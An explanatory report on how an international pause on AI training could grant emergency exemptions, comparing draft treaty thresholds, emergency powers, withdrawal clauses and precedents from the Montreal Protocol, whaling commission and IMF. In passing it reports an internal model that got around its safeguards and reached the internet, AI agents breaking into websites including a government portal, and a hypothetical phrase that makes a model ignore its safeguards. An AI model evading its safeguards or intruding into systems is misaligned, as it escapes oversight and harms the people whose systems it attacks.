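# Emergency and provisional approval of AI training under an international pause

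## What a training pause would forbid, and why an exemption might be needed quickly

An international pause on AI training is an agreement in which states forbid the largest computations that create or improve AI models, apply the ban to companies and laboratories on their territory, and let one another check compliance. People could still use existing models. Supporters want time to research how to make far more capable systems safe before anyone builds one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, contains detailed draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would delay, possibly for decades, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans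 at all cognitive tasks.

A ban this broad would also cover some training that member states want. They would need a way to grant exemptions, which permit a particular run that the pause would otherwise forbid. Under some treaties, member states decide on exemptions at a yearly meeting, after experts have fully examined each request. An applicant facing an attack or an epidemic may need a decision sooner.

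### Where governments stood in late 2026

As of December 2026, no international pause is in force, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to one. In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), President Trump played the idea down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, asked about Amodei's essay, complained of fearmongering and vicious competition. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

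The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced one result, an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, which does not cover training.

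Trump's position was slightly less absolute than the summit speech suggests. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quoted him saying afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the price of trillions of dollars in value. That leaves room for some joint rules, but a ban on large training runs would go much further.

Companies have paused work voluntarily, and each can resume when it chooses. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* described a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and a halt at OpenAI in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. The same article reported that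 Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States.

### How to measure a training run

A trained model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those numbers. Scher and colleagues define it to include the first large stage (pre-training), later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. Answering a user's question, which engineers call inference, does not count as training because it leaves the weights unchanged.

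The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as one multiplication, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For the speed of the hardware the usual yardstick is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. The total then follows from a simple product:

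FLOP used = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 × seconds of running × share of full speed achieved

The draft has three limits. The last column of the table applies the formula to sixteen H100s at full speed, because sixteen is the largest number of chips that could stay outside monitored facilities.

| Limit | FLOP | Rule | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Above it, a run needs approval and monitoring | About a week |
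| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Above it, further training of an existing model is banned | About ten weeks |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Above it, any training run is banned | About two years |

The middle limit is meant to prevent large modifications of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many of them had published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using those models. To restrict how far they can be modified, the proposal counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

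To get approval for a training run in the band above 10^22 FLOP, the state must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate in advance how many FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both agree in writing.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but no one can reliably predict those abilities before training. They set the Strict Threshold at 10^24 FLOP because that is slightly below what models near the state of the art used in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24), which leaves a margin for better methods. Frontier training runs have since grown far larger. In an interview with Nautilus, the statistician William Fithian estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if each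 chip only matched an H100 running at half speed, four months of training would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times the Strict Threshold.

Other proposals set the limit much higher. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, for instance, sets a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the draft, so many runs that the draft forbids could go ahead without an exemption. Fithian and his co-authors instead propose a ten-year pause in which factories stop making chips that can train new models and make chips useful only for inference. An emergency run would then depend on whatever older, training-capable chips were still in service.

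### What a yearly cycle costs

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, has a yearly procedure for exempting some uses of methyl bromide, a gas that growers use to kill pests in soil. After the phase-out date, a government can nominate a "critical use" for which it has found no workable substitute. It files the nomination around January, and a technical committee gives a first view before a working group of the member states meets in the middle of the year. The government can answer questions, and the committee then makes its final recommendation. The member states decide at their annual meeting, usually in the last months of the year, and the permitted use begins in the following calendar year or the one after. The process takes between roughly eleven months and nearly two years from filing to use.

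Growers can manage with this because they know a season or more ahead which pests they will face. AI has been changing faster. METR, an American research organisation, measures systems by task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for work that the system completes at a set success rate. The UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, and Anthropic in June, both estimated that this length had recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a twelve-month wait and more than fiftyfold during a 23-month wait. The trend is less certain for the longest tasks, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable for tasks longer than sixteen hours.

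The doubling time matters only to the extent that some developers stay out of the pause or cheat. Those who comply would have stopped their large runs and given up much of the research that improves training methods, so their progress should have slowed a great deal. If every developer complied, an applicant delayed by a year would lose little ground to others. Even with some developers outside, the doubling time may overstate their pace, since a non-member cut off from new chips could not grow as the leading companies did in 2025 and 2026.

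Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". A single twelve-month review would use up about half of that lead.

### Who might claim urgency

One reason an exemption might be needed quickly is that a rival is training outside the pause, either a state that never joined or a hidden project inside a state that did. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as dangerous training needs fewer chips, the first check to fail is the search for hidden computing capacity. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Ownership records are also incomplete.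 The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. A site running 10,000 H100-equivalents at full speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so other states might well learn of an illegal run only after it had finished.

Training a competing model may not be the right response to a covert project. Scher and colleagues rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project. They concede that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that asked for permission to catch up would be proposing a middle course between keeping the pause and abandoning the agreement, and the other members would have reason to fear that one such permission would restart the race.

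A model that millions of people already use might turn out to have a dangerous flaw that further training would fix, such as a short phrase that makes it ignore its safeguards. Under the draft, retraining that used less than 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP it would have to wait for two sets of inspectors, and above 10^23 it would need an exemption. The case for acting quickly is strongest where hospitals or utilities depend on the model and cannot switch it off. Where they can, withdrawing it for a while may be safer than retraining it in a hurry. If the weights are public, retraining will not fix copies whose holders choose not to update them.

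During an epidemic, a health ministry might want to train a model on data about a new pathogen to look for drugs or vaccines, and a year's delay could lead to more deaths. Some of this demand is predictable. Scher and colleagues list medical technology among the fields that could receive standing permission in advance, including for runs above the Strict Threshold. The more training is permitted this way, the fewer requests will need an emergency decision. The same skill in biology can also be used for harm, and Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology in which attack is cheap and defence infeasibly difficult.

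The last case, an attack that existing models cannot counter, is the closest to current politics. Daily Sabah noted that OpenAI's agents have broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. Amodei predicted in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. That period is shorter than one methyl bromide exemption cycle. Bessent has already made the defensive argument in its broadest form. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that he called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

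The argument that new models must be trained to stay ahead of attackers would, as a general policy, rule out any pause, because there will always be some attacker. An exemption would need a narrower argument about a particular attack and a particular gap in the defence. Scher and colleagues doubt even the narrower argument in many cases. They expect some technologies to have no adequate defence, and they expect attackers to outpace defenders for a period even where defence eventually wins, as it may with computer networks. An applicant would describe that period as the emergency, and the strength of its case would depend on whether a new model could be trained, tested and put to use before the period ended.

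### Why speed is dangerous

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a co-author of the draft, explains why a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding, but the finished model can run on just a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. A state that deleted a model in good faith might still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Each checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, is another file to account for. By contrast, a government that approves too much methyl bromide one year can approve less the next.

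Barnett's argument concerns models that could cause catastrophe, or that could become, or help someone build, a model that does. Many models trained for an emergency would not be dangerous in this way, but reviewers would have to decide before the run, when nobody can be sure. If the emergency is real, waiting also does harm, and that harm could be permanent too.

### A request to test the rules

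In a hypothetical case, a member of a pause that uses the draft's limits reports an attack on its computer networks that no existing model can counter. It asks to train a new defensive model from scratch with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, starting within days.

That is five times the Strict Threshold, so the run is illegal without an exemption. If the state used the same amount of computing to retrain a model from before the agreement, it would use fifty times the limit for that kind of training. Under a cap of 10^27, the run would need no exemption. It would take about twelve days on 10,000 H100-equivalents at half speed, or about four months on 1,000. A twelve-month review would last some thirty times as long as the run on the larger cluster.

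The size of the run is not unusual by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24. With 2025 methods, the state would get a model similar to ones anyone can already download, which makes approval less risky but also makes it harder to see why existing models would not be enough. Better methods would make approval riskier and the need for a new model easier to see. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between three and sixty a year. At the lowest of those rates, if research had continued, the same run three years later would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent such gains, so the danger of approving the request would depend partly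 on how well they had worked.

The state cannot wait for an annual meeting. The draft's only clearly time-limited emergency power lets the head of the coalition's technical body change the thresholds for thirty days.

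## Emergency powers in the proposed AI agreements

### A power to change the limits for thirty days

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would be run by an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips and check how states use them. The Council appoints the head of the technical body, the Director-General, for four years. Ordinarily the Director-General proposes changes to the technical rules, and either government can veto them. Under Article III(4)(d)(i), where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds for training, the number of chips allowed together outside a monitored facility, and the boundary between permitted and forbidden research. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and one member's veto is enough to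 end it.

The clause covers "changes" but does not specify whether the Director-General may raise a limit as well as lower it. It could help an applicant who wants an exemption only if increases are allowed.

Much of the commentary suggests that the emergency power is meant for lowering thresholds. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden improvements in training methods. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The next such improvement could come with little warning, and a Director-General who learned of it could lower the thresholds the same day. The draft also has a separate procedure for permitting runs above the Strict Threshold, through the carve-outs in Article IV, and this procedure would be partly redundant if the Director-General could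 raise the threshold.

The wording could also be read as permitting more training. A cyberattack that no existing model can stop is a security risk, and refusing to train a better model is a kind of inaction. In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to adjust the thresholds "however merited", which could include raising them.

If the clause allows only tightening, it doesn't help the state in the hypothetical case, which would have to seek a carve-out. If it allows loosening, the Director-General could make one run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP legal only by raising the Strict Threshold for every member, which is more than the state asked for. American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve each run, so they could reject runs by other members. But the Director-General could also raise the Monitored Threshold, below which runs need no approval. By raising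 it far enough to exempt these runs from inspection, one official would have suspended both of the agreement's main controls on training.

Expiry after thirty days is a much better safeguard for a lowered threshold than for a raised one. When a lowered threshold expires, states can restart the runs they stopped and have lost little but time, whereas models trained under a raised threshold still exist after it expires. If the Director-General lowers a threshold because of a dangerous discovery, the United States or China alone can use its veto to bring back the old one after thirty days, even if the danger remains.

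It is unclear how soon a veto takes effect. Article III gives each Council member a veto over decisions of the technical body, and Scher and colleagues note that its rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". Under the emergency clause, however, changes stay in force for thirty days. If the veto applies from the first day, an urgent applicant could lose its permission in the middle of a run. If it applies only after thirty days, the run could finish before a government that thinks it dangerous can restore the limit. Negotiators could remove most of the doubt by restricting this clause to lowering limits and writing a separate power to approve single runs, with a named applicant and a cap on size.

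### Ordinary approval

Most applicants would need the written approval of the American and Chinese inspectors, which Article IV requires for runs between the Monitored Threshold and the Strict Threshold. Either inspector may refuse or demand modifications. They have no deadline, so not responding has the same effect as refusing.

If both inspectors are willing, approval could come quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspection teams should be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within twelve hours. They also want inspectors to have continuous access to the chips at first, so someone may already be at the site. The examination could take longer than the journey, because inspectors must check that the training code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. If a defensive model needed a new method, the technical body would have to add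 it to the list first, and the Director-General cannot change the Whitelist under the thirty-day power.

The double approval causes the most trouble when the applicant suspects one of the two governments of the attack. The applicant would then need written permission from that government's inspector, who would also review the code of the defensive model. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they had read, so the applicant might prefer not to apply.

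Stopping a run is easier than starting one. During a run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, and if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause of that run or a whole class of runs. The pause has no thirty-day limit and lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue.

Above the Strict Threshold, exemptions take the form of carve-outs, which the technical body may authorise for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out needs no advance vote, only the absence of a veto, so in principle it could be the fastest exemption in the draft. It has no expiry date and does not depend on urgency. However, an urgent applicant may have difficulty meeting the safety test. A hospital's model for reading scans might pass easily, but a model that can defeat a sophisticated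 cyberattack would be harder to approve because it could probably also help carry one out.

A government that could get neither approval nor a carve-out might train without authorisation and try to justify it afterwards. Under Article II, members assume that any development which breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation is aimed at creating superintelligence. The draft has no necessity defence that would rebut this assumption. Article IV is more lenient towards a state that discovers a run above "the designated thresholds" on its territory. The state must report and halt the run, which may resume only with the technical body's approval. Read literally, this would let the technical body approve the rest of an illegal run. But Scher and colleagues may have meant it to cover only medium-sized, unreported runs, and a state that relied on the literal reading would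 be taking a large risk.

### Moving chips in an emergency

Under Article V(6), a state normally gives fourteen days' notice before moving AI chips and waits for the technical body to approve. In an emergency, it may move the chips first for "safety or security reasons". A fire or flood at a data centre would be an obvious case. The state then notifies the technical body and the Executive Council as soon as practicable, and the technical body verifies that the transfer took place as reported.

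This is the only provision in these articles that lets a state act before anyone approves. It can work for chips because inspectors can count them afterwards. Each state keeps a register of the chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, and updates it at least every ninety days. Inspectors can tell from a count whether any chips have disappeared, but not what the chips computed on the way, and a large cluster could finish an illegal run before the next count. To exploit this gap, a state would need a second data centre ready with power, cooling and networking, which other states might notice. The draft does not define safety or security reasons or set a date by which the chips must be back under monitoring.

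The clause could save the state under attack up to two weeks in assembling a cluster, but the state would still need permission to train.

### A version with votes and deadlines

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shares much of its wording with the draft by Scher and colleagues. The two drafts have the same training limits and thirty-day emergency power, but different institutions and defaults.

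| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | At first, the United States and China | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Keeping an emergency change after thirty days | Every Council member must agree | Majority vote, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus |
| Run between the Monitored and Strict Thresholds | Both inspectors must approve in writing | Thirty days without a reply count as approval |
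| Carve-outs, including for runs above the Strict Threshold | Technical body decides; any Council member can veto | Two-thirds of the Council must vote in favour |

Under the rule on the website, an ordinary application is approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, whereas under Scher and colleagues' draft the run stays blocked if the inspector does nothing. Automatic approval gives the agency's officials a reason to read the file. The protection is limited, however, because the agency can extend the thirty days as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. The applicant can appeal against excessive delay to the agency's director or to the Council. The rule would help a developer that needs to retrain a model with a dangerous flaw and can limit the harm for a month, but one that must start within days would still have to persuade the agency to answer early.

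Approval by silence is especially dangerous in a crisis, such as a spreading epidemic or weekly computer attacks, when many requests may arrive in the same week. An agency with too few experts would have to send extension notices for all of them or let some be approved unexamined.

Neither text allows approval by silence for runs above the Strict Threshold. The applicant with the 5 × 10^24 FLOP model needs a carve-out under both, and which text suits it better depends on which states support it. The website's Council requires a two-thirds vote, which is ten votes if all fifteen members take part. A state that the United States supports and China distrusts could win those ten votes, but a Chinese veto would stop it under Scher and colleagues' draft. A state on good terms with both governments but few others would do better under that draft, since it would need only their approval.

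The two proposals differ in a similar way after an emergency change of thresholds. On the website's Council, ten members make a quorum, and if only those ten attend and vote, six can keep a change in force even if the United States and China both object. This rule would make an emergency permission easier to extend, but the two governments with the most to lose would be less likely to join. Scher and colleagues chose a small Council because an agreement that a few parties can modify is more responsive, and because any workable agreement needs both countries.

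The two texts also treat confidential information differently. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text, the agency keeps details of declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Under Scher and colleagues' text, the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each can check independently. An applicant building a defence would have more reason to trust the first arrangement, but the other members would have to trust the agency.

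### Proposals with no fast route to training

Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* two years before these texts, while working at the AI company Conjecture. The treaty's article "Emergency response plans" requires each state to develop and test a way to quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development, for instance by ending a training run before or just after it crosses the limit, or by cutting off access to a model already in use. States must repeat the tests regularly.

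Miotti's operative articles contain no exemption for urgent training runs. The members review the training limit at a conference in Geneva at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it over time as training methods improve. Leaders could report threats to each other through an international hotline, but the person answering could not authorize training. A future agency could adjust the limit, but the treaty commits states only to negotiate its creation. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, but an applicant would be very unlikely to produce that evidence within a week.

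Miotti's ban is also broader, covering the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the limit. An exemption for a training run would therefore be useless unless it also let the state keep and operate the finished model. The wide ban would help an emergency system, because the authorities could attach conditions to possession and require deletion when the emergency ended, though they would still have to find every copy.

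Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that writers on such agreements have focused on the restrictions and said little about how states would loosen or end them. He recommends that the limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for resuming development safely. When those conditions are met, the limit rises for everyone. He proposes no exemption for a single urgent training run in the meantime, but a state can withdraw from the agreement in extraordinary circumstances.

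### Exempting safety work as a class

An agreement can reduce the number of urgent requests by exempting some kinds of work from the ban. The carve-outs do this for fields such as medicine, and a proposal for American law would do it for AI research.

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. According to a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei would restrict what a company may do with a model it has already trained, but he does not want to stop training runs in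 general.

Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company may lengthen it over time. Work on alignment (making a model's aims match those of its developers), security and safety is exempt, so Anthropic's researchers may use a new model for such work on the first day. They need not show that the work is urgent, so nobody has to judge whether a claimed emergency is real.

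The exemption depends on whether work counts as safety, not on how urgent it is. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but, as the blog notes, he does not say that anyone checks the fourteen days, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators with access to the job records could compare what each job did with the label the company gave it.

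Even an honest evaluator would find some jobs hard to classify. To build the defensive model in the hypothetical case, a developer might use its newest system to find weaknesses in software, write corrections and train a successor on the results. It could fairly call this security work, but the successor would also be better at finding weaknesses to exploit, and probably better at programming in general. If the evaluator classified the work as capability research, the developer would have to wait the full period, because the agency in Amodei's proposal can lengthen the wait but not shorten it. An urgent applicant would therefore try hard to have its work classified as security.

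Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. His estimates are highly uncertain, and he supports the idea but wants a longer period. A longer wait would slow development more, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to describe their work as safety research.

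Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary 14-day wait far too short to matter. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits would total 84 days.

A company under pressure does not need an emergency clause if it can amend its own policy, while a member of a treaty would need the consent of other states. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to a scale of AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model under a policy that had no public definition of the fourth. A spokesperson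 called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The promise concerned definitions rather than emergencies, but a company could revise its emergency rules in the same way.

### Leaving the agreement

A state that cannot get an exemption may decide to withdraw. Several arms control treaties allow this if the state discloses the extraordinary events that led it to leave. Finke cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. He recommends a similar clause for AI, partly because states that see no plausible way out are more likely to break the rules. Such clauses have a mixed record. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

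Withdrawal clauses usually have a notice period, during which the state remains bound. Finke bases its length on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre took about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied earlier.

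Finke assumes that the limit is about what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft are far lower. A rival could pass the Strict Threshold within days using a 10-megawatt site, which it could build sooner than a large data centre or might already have. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period should then be shorter than four months, and he accepts that faster construction would change his figure. A shorter period would give the other members less time to verify the rival's project or persuade the departing state to stay. Reliable monitoring of chips outside the agreement would ease the problem, because members could detect the rival's preparations and give notice earlier.

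States might also try to leave without a withdrawal clause. Finke cites Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal, under narrow conditions, after a fundamental change of circumstances. He finds it hard to predict which cases would qualify, but suggests that a likely one is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That argument looks weak because Article 62 concerns changes that the parties did not foresee. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement as one of the main threats to it, so any negotiators who had read their draft would have foreseen such a rival.

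Withdrawal is also a drastic step for a state that needs only one model. It would free the state from every limit, and other states might follow. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the state would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. Even the suspicion that a state might leave counts against it, because the Executive Council must weigh the risk of withdrawal before it lets one member transfer chipmaking equipment to another.

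Four months' notice might be tolerable for a government watching a rival build a data centre, but it would be too long for a government already under attack, whose defensive training run might take twelve days. That government would probably give notice in the hope of getting an exemption, and the other members would have until the notice expired to decide what to offer.

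## Decisions taken between annual meetings

A government that gives notice of withdrawal hoping to win an exemption is trying to force an answer before the next annual meeting. Many treaties let members decide between meetings without such a threat. Lawyers call a decision made this way intersessional.

The process usually starts with a request to the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. For a training run, the state would give its size in FLOP, the location of the chips, the training code, the reason the run cannot wait and its plans for the finished weights. The secretariat checks that the file is complete but does not judge the request. If the deadline for an answer runs from the day the secretariat accepts the file as complete, a missing document can delay the answer by several days, and an official who wants to delay a request can keep asking for more documents.

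Technical experts then write a short opinion. In a full review they might test the applicant's claims independently, but in a few days they can do little more than judge whether the claims are plausible. They can consider, for example, whether the size of the run fits its purpose and whether an existing model would do the job. The secretariat sends the request and the opinion to the states that will decide, and later reports the decision to the next full meeting. There, the other members can ask questions and decide what happens to any permission still in use.

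Treaties differ mainly in who decides between annual meetings. The decision may fall to a standing council, a small group of members that can meet at short notice. Alternatively, the secretariat may ask every member to vote in writing or electronically by a fixed date, or the members may hold a special session, an extra meeting open to all of them.

### Special sessions

In November 2003, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Nairobi and failed to agree on methyl bromide exemptions for 2005, the year developed countries had to phase out the gas. The United States wanted large exemptions lasting several years, while the European Community wanted exemptions that were reviewed yearly and shrank over time. To break the deadlock, the parties held the Protocol's first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal on 24–26 March 2004. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties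 to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) describes the meeting in detail.

The United States had filed its request in February 2003, according to the campaign group Beyond Pesticides, so it waited about thirteen months for an answer, including four after the failure in Nairobi. The delay did little harm, because the exemptions were for the following year.

The Montreal meeting needed only three days because most of the work was already done. The background papers that UNEP, the UN's environment programme, posted for delegates included expert reports from May and October 2003. The experts finalised their recommendations in February, and governments held informal talks in Buenos Aires on 4 and 5 March and in Montreal on the day before the meeting. The delegates then approved 13,256 tonnes for eleven countries, for 2005 only. The Americans and Europeans had resolved their differences by setting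 two limits, one on how much growers could use and a lower one on how much manufacturers could newly produce. Existing stocks had to cover the gap. The delegates left the decision on multi-year exemptions to the next ordinary meeting.

The International Whaling Commission has twice used a special meeting to reverse a decision about bowhead whales, which Alaska Native communities hunt for food. It banned the hunt at its annual meeting in June 1977. The Commission was already planning a special meeting on sperm whales in Tokyo that December, and the United States had the bowhead ban added to the agenda. *Canadian Delegation Report* (Martin, 1978) describes the result from the Canadian commissioner's point of view. The secretariat sent out a draft agenda 100 days ahead and a provisional agenda 60 days ahead, as the rules required. The Commission's scientists repeated that killing any bowheads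 could hinder the stock's recovery. The United States asked for a limit of 15 whales landed or 30 struck, with the struck count including whales that escape wounded. Canada suggested six. The members settled on 12 landed or 18 struck, and Canada voted against it.

That was about six months after the ban, and the new quota was not yet binding. Under the whaling convention, a change takes effect ninety days after the Commission notifies its members, and a government that objects in time is exempt. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Amendments to the Schedule* (1978) dates the first notice to 20 December, so the quota could not take effect before 20 March 1978, about nine months after the ban. The June decision was subject to the same waiting period and became binding only in late October.

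In May 2002 the Commission's annual meeting in Shimonoseki, Japan, refused to renew the bowhead quota. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, attributes the refusal to Japan in *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018). A special meeting in Cambridge approved a new quota that October.

Special sessions need not take this long. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must meet within thirty days of a request supported by a third of them. Governments can meet even faster where they keep permanent delegations in one city. The UN General Assembly opened an emergency session on Ukraine on 28 February 2022, the day after the Security Council called for it, and voted on 2 March. But the diplomats were voting on a political resolution and had no technical file to examine.

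### A council that decides within days

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency. Its resident Executive Board approves the loans. In 1997 the board had 24 directors acting for some 180 countries. The Fund adopted a faster procedure for crises in 1995, after a recommendation by the G7 group of large industrial democracies.

The IMF's *Emergency Financing Mechanism* (1995) keeps every step of an ordinary loan but overlaps them. The Fund's management first judges, in consultation with the Board, that a country faces an exceptional threat to its financial stability. It informs the Board at once, with a likely timetable, and circulates a short report on the country's economy as soon as it can. The staff brief the directors regularly during negotiations with the government, so the directors already know the case when the loan papers arrive.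 The staff aim to circulate those papers within about five days of agreeing on terms, and the Board can decide 48 to 72 hours later. A full review follows within one to two months.

South Korea announced on 21 November 1997 that it would ask the IMF for help, and CNNfn's *South Korea seeks $20B* (1997) put the request at $20 billion. IMF negotiators reached Seoul on 26 November and found that at most $9 billion of the country's $24 billion in official reserves was usable, while $15 billion of foreign debt would fall due by the end of the year. According to *Asian Flu*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, the Board had tentatively planned to meet on 18 December. It met on 4 December instead, thirteen days after the announcement, and approved about $21 billion. The IMF's *Press Release No. 97/55* (1997) confirms that the Fund used the emergency procedure. Korea could draw about $5.6 billion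 immediately, and further instalments depended on reviews two and five weeks later.

The thirteen days leave out some earlier preparation. A Fund mission had examined the Korean economy in October, the Fund's second-in-command ordered a draft briefing paper in early November, and its head secretly met the finance minister and the central bank governor in a Seoul hotel on 16 November. Indonesia's loan took longer that autumn under the same procedure. The Board approved it on 5 November, four weeks after Indonesia's president announced the request on 8 October. The government had signed its commitments on 30 October, so the Board took only six days. Negotiating the conditions, above all which insolvent banks to close, took nearly all the rest of the time.

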